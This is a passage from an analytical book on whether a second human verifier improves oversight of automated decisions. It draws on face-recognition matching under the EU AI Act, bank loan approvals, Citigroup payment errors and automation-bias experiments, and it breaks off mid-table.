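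The book applies Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to a reviewer who takes the blame for a system's failure but lacked the authority or information to prevent it. Its example is a person who reviews 300 proposals a day from an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own. In that case, the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed rather than that it worked. No court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses such an agent and the person who reviews its proposals, so it is uncertain how judges would treat two verifiers of a face match.

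Within the organisation, a second signature can double the blame, since a written warning is no milder when a colleague receives one too. But the verifiers may still feel less responsible, as participants with a partner did in the simulated chemical plant. Lambsdorff expects the four-eyes principle to spread responsibility in this way. Schickora interprets the larger bribes that clients paid to pairs who shared the money differently. The officials split the income, but each remained fully responsible for the harm, so clients may have had to compensate both for a guilty conscience. He did not measure guilt, and the clients may instead have realised that half a bribe is less tempting.

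How an employer assigns blame affects how much reason each verifier has to be careful. For the same officer, whose colleague rejects 80 per cent of false matches, the table compares her expected blame with what she would face working alone.

| How the employer assigns blame | Her expected blame for approving a false match |
|---|---|
| She works alone | 100% |
| Both are fully to blame if harm occurs | 20% |
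| They share the blame equally if harm occurs | 10% |
| Each is fully to blame for a wrong approval, even if the other stops it | 100% |

Doubling the blame for harmful results does not make up for the protection the first verifier gets from her colleague's check. To have as much reason to be careful as she did without that check, she must answer for her own approval. This requires the employer to find out about mistakes that the second verifier caught. But blaming people for every wrong approval can lead a nervous verifier to protect herself by rejecting correct matches that are difficult to judge.

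Liability law does not settle the matter either. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to claim damages, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has not replaced it. According to Laux, the draft appeared not to cover cases in which a human overseer stood between the AI's output and the damage, so it might not have helped the banned supporter. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, gives claimants access to evidence and makes some defects easier to prove. Because it concerns defective products, it is more useful against the software's maker than against a club whose staff approved matches carelessly.

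A log with two names makes it harder for either verifier to deny involvement later. It does not prove that both people checked the match, or that the second felt free to refuse. Two approvals four seconds apart are reasonable grounds for an investigation, but even approvals ten minutes apart could come from officers who agreed on the answer together.

The log also leaves out people whose decisions may have mattered more. Laux points out that developers influence an AI system's results when they set its thresholds. If a manager lowers the similarity score at which the software proposes a match, the verifiers will probably see more false matches, but the manager's name won't appear beside theirs. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe a similar imbalance in how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. A verifier who knows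 about the bias can still follow a score that the provider displayed in large red figures. An investigation that considers only the two verifiers would miss these influences on their decision.

### Evidence that the rule deters misuse

The share of false matches that verifiers catch is a poor measure of deterrence, because a search that an officer decides not to run never produces a match. Refused searches are more informative, if the second verifier sees the reason for each search and records why she refused. A force should also count the requests that officers withdraw when a colleague asks a question.

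A low number of refusals could mean that officers have stopped making improper requests or that their colleagues approve everything. To find out which, someone outside the unit could examine a random sample of approved searches. If the total number of searches falls after the force introduces the rule, and the sample contains fewer searches without a proper purpose, this would support deterrence. If the total falls because officers no longer search for suspects in ordinary burglaries, the extra step has mainly discouraged legitimate work.

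Disciplinary findings would show whether anyone is held accountable for misuse. The most persuasive cases would be those a second verifier reported, since they would show that a wrongdoer cannot count on a colleague's silence. It also matters who is penalized. If a force disciplines verifiers for approving 200 matches a shift but never the manager who set that target, Green's criticism applies.

Complaints test accountability from the perspective of the person affected. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that the AI Act lets people complain to market surveillance authorities and obtain explanations of decisions that significantly affect their rights. But a man who never learns that software identified him cannot use either remedy, so a small number of complaints is not reassuring by itself. A better measure is how often authorities that receive a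 justified complaint can establish who approved the match and why, and then make the organisation lift the ban or change its procedure.

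## Whether a second approval has reduced errors and losses in banks

Comparing default rates for loans that needed a second approval with those for loans that didn't is misleading, because banks ask for a second approval when a loan looks risky. At one large bank, 3.18 per cent of the mortgages that needed a second approval defaulted, compared with 2.81 per cent of those that a loan officer could approve alone. The second approver may still have prevented many defaults.

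### Mortgages just above and below a threshold

In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) got around this problem by using the bank's own approval rule and data on about 75,000 mortgage applications from 2008 to 2011. The working paper (Berg, 2014) describes the procedure. A loan officer entered the applicants' income, debts and other details, and software calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. These two figures determined whether the loan officer could approve the loan alone or needed a risk manager's approval. The bank rejected applicants rated 9 or worse.

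Until April 2009, risk managers decided only on loans that exceeded the property's value. In May 2009 the bank extended the rule to some smaller loans with poor ratings. For a loan of 90 to 100 per cent of the property's value, a loan officer could still approve it alone if the rating was 1 to 5, but now needed a risk manager's approval if the rating was 6 to 8.

Applicants rated 6 are slightly riskier than those rated 5 but otherwise similar, so without a second approver they should default slightly more often. Under the new rule, 4.36 per cent of the loans rated 5 defaulted within two years, but only 2.54 per cent of those rated 6. Before May 2009, loan officers approved both groups alone, and there was no such drop. After allowing for the trend on each side of the threshold, Berg estimates that the risk managers reduced the odds of default by 66 per cent, or about 2.8 percentage points.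 The estimate assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold, and the bank's staff told Berg that they did not use the threshold for pricing or other purposes.

Berg also found that, after the change, the odds of default fell by almost 60 per cent more for loans that newly needed a risk manager's approval than for loans whose approval rule stayed the same. The drop came abruptly in May 2009, so the gradual economic recovery probably does not explain it.

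Loan officers could have biased the comparison by adjusting an applicant's details until the software no longer required a second approval. The bank's system kept their first entries, so Berg could group the loans by those instead. Grouping the loans this way reduced the estimated effect only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

### Why the risk managers helped

The risk managers never spoke to the borrowers. They received the documents electronically and could ask the loan officer questions by email or telephone. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishing, but had not budgeted for the work and could not afford it on their income. The risk manager refused the loan. The loan officer had the same documents but also had a reason to overlook the problem, because the bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent. It paid risk managers a fixed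 salary and held them responsible if too many borrowers defaulted.

Berg thinks these opposing incentives explain the result. If the risk managers' greater experience explained it, they should have made more difference when the loan officer was a beginner, but he found no sign of this. DeYoung (2014), who discussed the study at a conference, called the results large and very robust but wanted to know more about what caused them. Berg did not compare the risk managers with a second loan officer who was also paid by volume, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from the incentives and how much from having a second person.

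Some of the benefit may have come from loan officers behaving differently. In slides for a talk in Chicago, *Playing the devil's advocate* (May 2014), Berg compares risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. He notes that the Church rarely rejected candidates, because the advocate's presence was enough to enforce appropriate behaviour. Similarly, a loan officer who expects a sceptical reader may drop a hopeless application before anyone has to refuse it, whereas social loafing would make the officer less careful.

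A bank can avoid defaults by refusing nearly everyone, so fewer defaults do not prove that the second approval was worthwhile. Suppose that five of 100 applicants would default within two years. The risk managers refuse 20 applicants, about the share they refused in the study, and two of the other 80 (2.5 per cent) default. The remaining three defaulters must be among the 20 refused, so the risk managers have also turned away 17 people who would not have defaulted in that time.

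The bank probably still gained from this. In this example, 15 per cent of the refused loans would have defaulted within two years, or about 7.5 per cent a year. The bank expected to recover 69 per cent of an average loan that needed a risk manager if it defaulted, so it would have lost about 2.3 per cent a year on the refused loans, more than its profit margin of around 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that refusals alone reduced defaults. If loan officers also became more careful, the refused applicants were less risky than this suggests.

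### Small businesses and inflated ratings

The results were less encouraging in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015), which covers 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. The banks all used the same software, which calculated a score from a company's accounts and payment history. The loan officer then answered seven questions on topics such as the quality of the company's management, and the software combined the score and answers into a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The loan officer could override this rating by giving a written reason.

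Seventy-seven per cent of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer, who could correct them. Loan officers knew beforehand which ratings needed approval, because the banks' rules depended on the loan officer's rank and how much money was at stake. They also had a reason to want good ratings, because their pay and careers, unlike those of the credit officers, depended partly on how much they lent.

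Loan officers who expected a review used about as much of their own judgment in the ratings as those who did not, but their judgment was more favourable. For comparable companies, they proposed ratings 0.2 steps higher on average, equivalent to raising one company in five by one step. A loan officer who expects a colleague to lower a rating can compensate by proposing a higher one.

The credit officers seem to have expected this, but they corrected only part of it, lowering ratings by an average of 0.12 steps. They reversed about one step in six when a loan officer had overridden the software, but almost nothing when the loan officer had instead given favourable answers to the seven questions. An override is easy to spot because it comes with a written reason, whereas a credit officer who reads that the baker is an above-average manager has little evidence to check that against. Experienced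 loan officers relied more on favourable answers, while less experienced ones relied more on overrides.

The final ratings were slightly more generous with two people than with one. On average, loan officers' judgments raised ratings by 0.06 steps when nobody reviewed them and by 0.28 steps when somebody did. Reviewers' corrections reduced the 0.28 to 0.16. This comparison does not adjust for differences between the companies, and those in the reviewed group were larger.

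Brown and colleagues also compared 3,889 ratings at two of the banks with later defaults. Companies that a loan officer had rated more favourably defaulted less often than others with similar accounts, even when the loan officer expected a review, so the loan officers seem to have favoured companies that deserved it. However, the credit officers' corrections had no measurable connection with later defaults. The researchers conclude that the review did not improve the banks' predictions, and they doubt that the four-eyes principle manages risk effectively.

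The study's evidence on inflated ratings is stronger than its evidence on losses. It measured whether corrections predicted defaults, not whether banks lost less money when they required two approvals. It included only 161 defaults, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The evidence on inflated ratings is also limited. Only one bank had many ratings of both kinds, and its difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the loan officers' experience and gender.

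The two studies are compatible because a second lender is more useful when the evidence does not come only from the first. The risk managers in Berg's study could find a missing repair budget in the documents and refuse the loan, while the Swiss credit officers had to correct ratings that depended partly on a colleague's impression of a business owner.

### Two payments that went wrong at Citigroup

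Most public evidence on payments concerns failures. In August 2020, Citibank, part of Citigroup, meant to pay lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon $7.8 million in interest but sent them $900 million, as Lake (2025) recounts in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*. All three people in the bank's six-eye procedure misunderstood the same software settings, so the checker and the approver passed the maker's faulty entry. Citibank noticed the mistake the next day.

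Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and a court in New York ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned this decision in September 2022, according to *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022). Revlon's debt was not yet due, and the judges thought the payment was unusual enough to alert the lenders to a mistake that three people handling it had missed. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Lake adds that the affair led to a $400 million fine from a banking regulator.

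The second mistake was much larger but did less damage. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). Four small payments were stuck after a check for possible sanctions violations, so the bank's technology team told an employee to enter them on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field came filled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete.

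A second official checked the entry and also missed the mistake. The Irish Times does not report whether he saw only the completed entry or also the original order for $280. He could probably have caught the mistake without the order, since $81 trillion was more than one and a half times the value of all the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. A shared misunderstanding of the software can explain the Revlon payment, but here it seems more likely that the second official barely looked at the amount.

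A third employee found the mistake 90 minutes after the bank had posted the payment, by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances rather than by rechecking the entry. The bank reversed the payment several hours later and lost no money. Citigroup told Lake that a payment of this size could not have gone through and that other controls would have kept the money inside the bank.

These cases show how a second check can fail, but not how often it does. When a checker sends back a wrong payment, there is usually no court case or newspaper report. Citigroup had 13 "near misses" of at least $1 billion in 2023 and ten in 2024, in which it processed a wrong amount but could recover the money. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no comprehensive public count for the industry. To judge the value of payment checkers, one would also need to know how many wrong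 entries they stopped.

### Software as one of the two approvals

After the $81 trillion entry, Citigroup said it wanted to replace more manual work and automate its controls. Software could have compared each payment with the amount due and stopped both mistakes. It would also avoid the lapses that happen when employees get bored or assume that a colleague has already looked. If such a check works better than a tired employee, a bank might want to count it as one of the two approvals.

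Germany's current lending rules, which BaFin issued in June 2026, neither explicitly allow nor prohibit the use of software to cast the back-office vote. They refer to the "employee" responsible for that vote, which suggests that a person must cast it. A bank that used software for a large, risky loan would be relying on the lack of an express ban.

The same rules allow automated lending decisions. A bank must specify the products, customer groups and amounts for which it permits them, and manage the risks of the models it uses. The easiest way to reconcile this with the two-vote requirement is to automate loans that the bank has classified as low-risk, because these need only one vote. Under this reading, software can make a second vote unnecessary for a small consumer loan, but it does not supply the second vote on a factory loan.

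Even when a bank uses an advanced statistical model to value property offered as security, the bank is responsible for the model's performance and a human expert remains responsible for the valuation.

Software is a poor second approver if the first person controls the information it uses. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, examined almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications and found that loan officers paid by volume manipulated ratings significantly, even when the ratings depended only on facts and figures rather than personal impressions. If a loan officer enters too high an income, the software will base its rating on the wrong number. A program that obtained the income directly from the employer would provide a more independent check.

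A police force may also add an automated check to its face matches, for instance to block matches from very blurred images, but under the AI Act it cannot count this as one of the two confirmations.

### What kind of checker a match verifier is

| Second approver | What they can examine | Their aim compared with the first person's | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk manager for mortgages | The same documents, without meeting the borrower | Opposed: avoiding defaults instead of lending more | The borrower stops paying |
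| Credit officer for small businesses | The accounts and the loan officer's opinions | Partly opposed: accurate ratings instead of high ones | The company defaults |
| Payment checker | The entry and, if provided, the invoice or order | Usually the same | Balances do not match or somebody complains |
| Second verifier of a face match | The same two pictures and perhaps the software's score | Usually the same | Possibly never |

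The second verifier of a face match most resembles the payment checker. Both usually work for the same organisation as the person they check, have the same aim and look at much the same evidence. However, a payment checker can compare the amount with an invoice, whereas a verifier may not be able to tell whether two photographs show the same person. The verifier faces as much uncertainty as a lender but lacks the opposing incentives that seem to have helped Berg's risk managers, and is also less likely to learn about her mistakes. Berg's large effect is therefore weak evidence that a second verifier will prevent many false matches.

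A police force could make its second verifier more like a risk manager by telling her to look for reasons why the match might be false, and judging her by how well she finds them instead of by how many cases the unit solves. She would also need a reason not to reject everything. The bank's risk managers had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, but a similar quota would be dangerous for face matches, because a batch of candidates may not contain a correct one. The force could instead add test cases to her queue and count both her wrong rejections and her wrong confirmations.

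Different evidence, such as an alibi, could also help, as different figures did at Citigroup. But the experience of the Swiss banks suggests that the first officer may present a match more favourably if he expects a sceptical colleague. He might describe a vague shadow as a scar, or choose the frame where the thief looks most like the suspect. The second verifier should therefore receive the original footage as well as the still the first officer chose.

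## Whether two people shown the same machine match make two judgments

Giving the second verifier the original footage lets her question the choice of still, but both verifiers are judging a face that the same software picked. Suppose a club searches a million photographs for a flare thrower who is not among them. Unless the operator has set a minimum score, the software returns the most similar faces anyway, and the man at the top may look more like the thrower than the thrower's brother does. The first verifier approves the match because of this resemblance, and the second may approve it for the same reason, even if the two never speak.

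Lookalikes of this kind turn up because a search makes so many comparisons. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports that the European border agency Frontex requires automated passport gates to accept fewer than 0.1 per cent of mismatched faces. A gate makes one comparison per traveller, so it rarely lets an impostor through. At a 0.1 per cent error rate, a search of a million photographs would produce about 1,000 false candidates.

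### Lookalikes from a million passports

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people judge the results of such a search. Commercial software compared passport applicants with more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces for each. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Thirty-six students had to find the applicant or say that the list did not include them. They were right for 45 per cent of the adults and 39 per cent of the children.

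Practice did not help much. In a second experiment, 24 passport officers who used the software in their daily work were right 48 per cent of the time, the same rate as a group of 48 untrained people. Seven specialist examiners reached 69 per cent. Among the staff, accuracy was unrelated to years of employment.

White and colleagues think the search itself made the task harder. In an older experiment, people compared a face with ten others from a much smaller collection and made mistakes in 30 per cent of cases. In a comparison the researchers had not planned, participants unexpectedly did slightly better with non-white applicants. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software may have had more white lookalikes to choose from. The result fits the idea that a bigger pool yields more convincing false matches.

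When the applicant was absent, the students still picked somebody from about 55 per cent of the lists. If two such people made mistakes independently, both would pick somebody from about 30 per cent of these lists. They would pick the same wrong person from about 4 per cent of the lists if their choices were spread evenly over the eight faces, but from the full 30 per cent if one face looked so much like the applicant that everyone who picked somebody chose it. A second verifier who sees only the face the first chose cannot disagree by picking a different one.

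### The cost of shared mistakes

A correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how strongly two verifiers' mistakes coincide. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms a share *m* of false matches. Once the first verifier has wrongly confirmed a match, the chance that the second does too is *m* + ρ(1 − *m*) instead of just *m*. Both therefore wrongly confirm this share of false matches:

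*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

If each person wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, both will wrongly confirm 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12 per cent of them, three times the 4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

| Correlation (ρ) | False matches that both confirm | First verifier's wrong confirmations that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
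| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

When two verifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second verifier stops half as many mistakes as when their errors are independent. Two people still make fewer wrong confirmations than one, provided each checks as carefully as they would alone.

The forensic examiners' ratings of photograph pairs imply a correlation of only about 0.05. Those examiners worked without a machine's answer, and the pairs did not come from a search of a large database. The earlier example of 80 easy false matches and 20 close lookalikes gives a correlation of 0.25, although neither verifier influences the other. The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and none of the experiments with face recognition software described here measured the correlation between two trained verifiers.

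### How a machine's answer shifts one person's judgment

Software can also mislead people by labelling a pair of faces as a match. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed participants such labels beside pairs of faces. The labels were right in 60 per cent of cases, wrong in 20 per cent and "unresolved" in the rest. Wrong labels made participants less accurate, even when the researchers told them to ignore the labels.

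Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland twelve difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label that supposedly came from a computer or from another person. For each pair, the label read "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

| Label on the pair | Different-person pairs accepted as the same | Same-person pairs accepted as the same |
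|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers could tell matching from non-matching faces about as well with a label as without one, but the label changed how much resemblance they required before answering "same". For borderline pairs, it could move an answer by a full step, such as from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched. A label attributed to a human had almost the same effect as one attributed to a computer, which is a reason to hide the first verifier's answer from the second as well.

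A label that moves everyone by the same amount raises each verifier's error rate without necessarily making their errors more correlated. If two people each accept 19 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same false match 3.6 per cent of the time. If a "same person" label raises the individual rate to 25 per cent and the errors are still independent, the joint rate rises to 6.3 per cent. Individual errors have then risen by about a third and joint errors by almost three-quarters. The labelled pair still accepts far fewer false matches than one person without a label, but this advantage shrinks as their errors become more correlated and disappears at a correlation of about 0.68.

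Carragher and Hancock used more realistic labels in five online experiments. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and another 84 with the answers of a simulated system. To create these answers, the researchers took those of a real algorithm, which had classified all 168 pairs correctly, and reversed some for the pairs closest to its decision threshold. In the first experiment, they told participants that the system was right 97.6 per cent of the time. With its help, accuracy rose from 75 to 83 per cent, but participants would have done better still by copying every answer.

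They also accepted many of the system's mistakes. When the system wrongly labelled two different people as the same person, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, compared with 3 points in a control group that saw no labels. This comparison rests on only two pairs, but the last experiment supports it. In that experiment, the system made mistakes only on pairs that at least 89 per cent of people judged correctly without its help, yet participants often failed to correct it. Resemblance can hardly explain mistakes on such easy pairs. A wrong label can therefore lead two verifiers to make an error that neither would have made without it.

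An algorithm's answer probably influences people more when the image is poor. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the answer swayed people more when masks covered part of the faces. A blurred still from a stadium camera may similarly make both verifiers more likely to follow the algorithm.

Other details on the screen can mislead them too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had 149 people in the United States compare a robber's face with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the candidates were randomly given confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with the highest score 4.2 for similarity to the robber and the one with the lowest score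 3.2. But they accused candidates about equally often, whatever their scores.

In the other task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes. Of the participants who accused anyone, 51 per cent chose him, about twice the share who chose each of the other two. The tasks used different faces, so it is uncertain whether a criminal record is more misleading than a score. Even so, a police force that shows both verifiers the candidate's record gives them another reason to make the same mistake.

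### Two people with the same automated aid

The most direct comparison between one and two people comes from aviation. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid and to miss events the aid had not announced. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, describes a comparison of 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in a simple flight simulation. Participants tracked a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points.

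The aid announced most events correctly, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. If two people had made independent judgments and either could have stopped a mistake, the crews should have followed only about 1.8 of the wrong instructions.

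Only the "pilot" in each crew could press the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped to monitor the display and solved multiplication problems. The co-pilot could speak up but, unlike a second verifier under the AI Act, had no separate vote or veto. The experiment is therefore good evidence against simply seating a second person beside the first, but weaker evidence against separate verification.

The aid clearly caused some of the mistakes. In an earlier experiment that Skitka reports, people with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while people without it missed 0.2 of the same events. People with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, because the aid was usually right.

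Cymek and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an experiment in which students searched for defects on circuit boards that a robot had supposedly already checked. The robot had marked about 95 per cent of the defects. Students who saw its marks missed 34 per cent of the rest, compared with 15 per cent for students working alone.

If a second person also inspected after the robot, each missed 34 per cent of the unmarked defects, and their errors were independent, 12 per cent would get past both, slightly fewer than one person misses working without the robot. That advantage would disappear if the correlation between their errors were only about 0.17. At a correlation of 0.5, 23 per cent would get past both. This calculation concerns defects the machine overlooked, whereas a verifier must reject something the machine proposed. But in both tasks people have to keep looking after many correct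 results have given them reason to trust the machine.

Trust may also grow with use. Participants in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* trusted face recognition more after working with it. Two officers who use the same reliable software every day could both become less suspicious of it at the same time.

### What better algorithms leave for people

Face recognition has improved greatly. In American tests that White and colleagues cite, leading algorithms from around 2014 placed the right person among the top ten results in 80 to 97 per cent of searches of 1.6 million police photographs. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used an algorithm that classified all 78 pairs of faces correctly. Participants, who saw each pair for at most ten seconds, got 65 per cent right without its help.

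Better software produces fewer false matches, but those that remain may be harder for people to recognise. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 false matches are easy and 20 are lookalikes. Suppose a better algorithm removes 72 of the easy ones and none of the lookalikes.

| | Older algorithm | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| False matches that reach the verifiers | 100 | 28 |
| One verifier wrongly confirms | 20 | 12.8 |
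| Both verifiers wrongly confirm | 8 | 7.3 |
| Share of the first one's mistakes that the second stops | 60% | 43% |

The algorithm has removed 72 per cent of the false matches but only about 9 per cent of those that both people would confirm. The correlation falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.21, because the remaining cases are more alike. The second verifier stops a smaller share of mistakes, mainly because most of the remaining cases are difficult, and a force that measured only the correlation could miss this.

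Real algorithms would probably remove some lookalikes too, and they still make some mistakes that are obvious to people. A second person is especially useful for catching those mistakes, unless the machine's answer leads both verifiers to accept them. If the person sought is not in the database, a better algorithm can help only by returning nobody. That requires a threshold high enough to exclude the nearest lookalike, but a higher threshold also excludes some correct matches.

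People are also more likely to miss false matches when they are rare. White and colleagues included the applicant in half of their lists, although one estimate suggests that only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. They cite laboratory research in which people were worse at detecting mismatched faces when only one pair in ten was a mismatch. A club's verifiers could therefore become less useful as better software makes false matches rarer, even if their eyesight and training stay the same.

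### Reducing the machine's influence

Telling people to verify the machine's answer seems to do little. In the flight simulation, students who had learned that they must verify instructions followed an average of 3.3 of the six wrong ones, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference. Training that explained automation bias reduced the figure to 2.6, which supports the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of this bias. But this training did not help students notice events that the aid had missed.

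#### Hiding the score

Hiding the score has little downside if the software has already used it to select the candidate, but the benefit is uncertain. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) showed 180 people lists of 50 faces modelled on the Italian police system. Those who saw no similarity percentages were right in about 64 per cent of lists, compared with 58 per cent for those who saw them and 59 per cent for those who saw them but were told to ignore them. These differences could easily be due to chance.

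The results looked worse when participants saw one face at a time and the person they were looking for was absent. They wrongly picked somebody in 24 per cent of these lists without percentages, 44 per cent with percentages and 52 per cent when shown percentages but told to ignore them. The interaction between layout and percentages was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but showing one face at a time is the closest layout to verifying a single candidate, so a provider that wants to test whether hiding the score helps should start with it.

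Removing the similarity score while leaving the word "match" on the screen could backfire. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that people were equally accurate with a similarity score or a plain verdict, but the plain verdict made them more inclined to answer "same" and overconfident about difficult pairs. A verifier who sees a low score can at least tell that the case was difficult for the software.

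Even when scores are hidden, the order of the candidates can show which ones the machine rated highest. In a fingerprint experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers shuffled the results of database searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared first and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was correct. Shuffling every list would remove this clue, but an officer in a hurry could no longer start with the most likely candidates.

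A more serious limitation is that, even without a score or rank, verifiers can infer that the software rated the man they are shown as similar to the thrower. Hiding the score also doesn't make him look any less like the thrower, so the verifiers' judgments will still be correlated because of the resemblance itself.

A force can still use the score by averaging it with the human judgments afterwards, as Phillips and colleagues did. But if the score was used to choose the candidate in a search, it should not also count as separate evidence that he is the right man.

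#### Judging before seeing the result

Another option is to record a verifier's own judgment before showing the machine's. Hua and colleagues tested this sequence with 129 people in the United States. Participants saw a pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and recorded an answer. They then saw the answer of a simulated system, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their own.

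Their accuracy rose from 65 to 79 per cent. But when the system was wrong, they replaced a correct answer with its mistake in 138 of 774 cases (18 per cent). They did so in a third of the cases where their first answer had been a guess, and in 7 per cent of those where they had felt certain. Evidently, the machine can still influence people who have already committed to an answer. The experiment cannot show whether committing first reduces that influence, because no group saw the system's answer from the start.

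The participants also could not look at the faces again before revising their answers. A verifier who can reopen both pictures might see again the difference that led her to reject the match, and stand by her answer. But she might also look for features that support the machine's answer.

The verifier's first answer is worth keeping even if she later changes it. If she records "different" and then approves the match after seeing a score of 98 per cent, an auditor can see what changed her mind. A stricter rule would let her withdraw an approval after seeing the score but not add one. The score could then no longer lead her to change a correct rejection into a wrong confirmation, but she also couldn't correct a mistaken rejection. Much of the improvement in the experiment came from such corrections, so the stricter rule makes most sense where a wrong confirmation could lead to an arrest.

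In a search, the software chooses the candidate before anyone judges it. A force could hide this choice by mixing proposed matches with pairs that the software rates as different, so that verifiers could no longer assume that a pair on the screen was a proposed match. Checking the extra pairs would take time, and if they were obviously mismatched, verifiers would soon learn to recognise the real cases.

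#### Adding known false matches

Stewart and Kukucka propose placing known-innocent people among the candidates, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. They did not test this, but similar "fillers" are standard in eyewitness line-ups. Fillers would expose some careless choices that go unnoticed when every candidate is a possible suspect, because a verifier who chooses carelessly will sometimes pick someone who could not have committed the crime.

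For example, software could show each verifier the stadium still beside photographs of the season-ticket holder and five fillers who look equally like the thrower. If neither verifier could tell the faces apart and each guessed, both would choose the season-ticket holder only one time in 36. But if he resembled the thrower more than the fillers did, both would tend to choose him. The quality of the fillers therefore matters more than their number, and the club would need lawful access to suitable photographs.

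A force can also use known false matches to measure how correlated two verifiers' errors are. Suppose it gives two officers the same 200 false matches and each wrongly confirms 40. If their errors are independent, they should both confirm about eight of the same matches. If both confirm 24, the correlation is 0.5, and the force should look for a shared cause, such as the score on the screen or their training.

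At three minutes a case, this test takes each officer ten hours, which the force can spread over several months. Adding fillers to every list makes the lists longer, and Carragher and Hancock cite earlier research in which both novices and professionals made more mistakes as candidate lists grew. If an officer confirms a filler as a match, the software must also recognise it as a test and block any action against that person.

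## Whether keeping the verifiers separate restores scrutiny

A provider can hide the software's score from both verifiers and the first verifier's answer from the second. Cymek and Manzey tested the effect of hiding a partner's answer in two experiments published in 2022, which Cymek summarises. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing three tasks at once, including checking the quality of the chemicals. Some did this check alone, while others believed they were the first or second of two people to check the same chemicals.

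In one experiment, the second person did not see the first one's verdicts, and both worked about as hard as people working alone. In the other, the second person saw the verdicts of a partner who made almost no mistakes. The first person still worked as hard as someone working alone, but the second checked much less and did not put the saved effort into a parallel task that only they were responsible for. Cymek and colleagues add that second inspectors relaxed over time as they learned how reliable their partner was, and so missed more of the partner's few mistakes than people working alone did. The pairs in both experiments still found more defects than individuals.

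### Searching images with and without a partner's marks

Cymek later repeated the comparison with people who had only one task. They searched for the letter E in 320 noisy images that imitated mammograms and had to ignore the similar letter F. One image in ten contained an E, and there were 36 Es in total. Participants uncovered the blurred images with the mouse, as in the circuit-board experiment. A coloured frame appeared as a warning if they spent more than about nine seconds on an image.

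Sixty people took part in the version with hidden marks and 57 in the version with visible marks, with about 20 people in each role. Partners sat apart, and their computers only appeared to exchange results. Cymek combined their answers afterwards and counted a letter as found if either partner had marked it. In the version with visible marks, the second inspectors saw marks that Cymek had prepared, which were all correct for the first three-quarters of the images. The last quarter had no marks, as if a reliable colleague had become tired, so the second inspectors could find nine letters that their partner had apparently missed.

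| Who searched | Letters found, marks hidden | Letters found, marks visible (last quarter only) |
|---|---|---|
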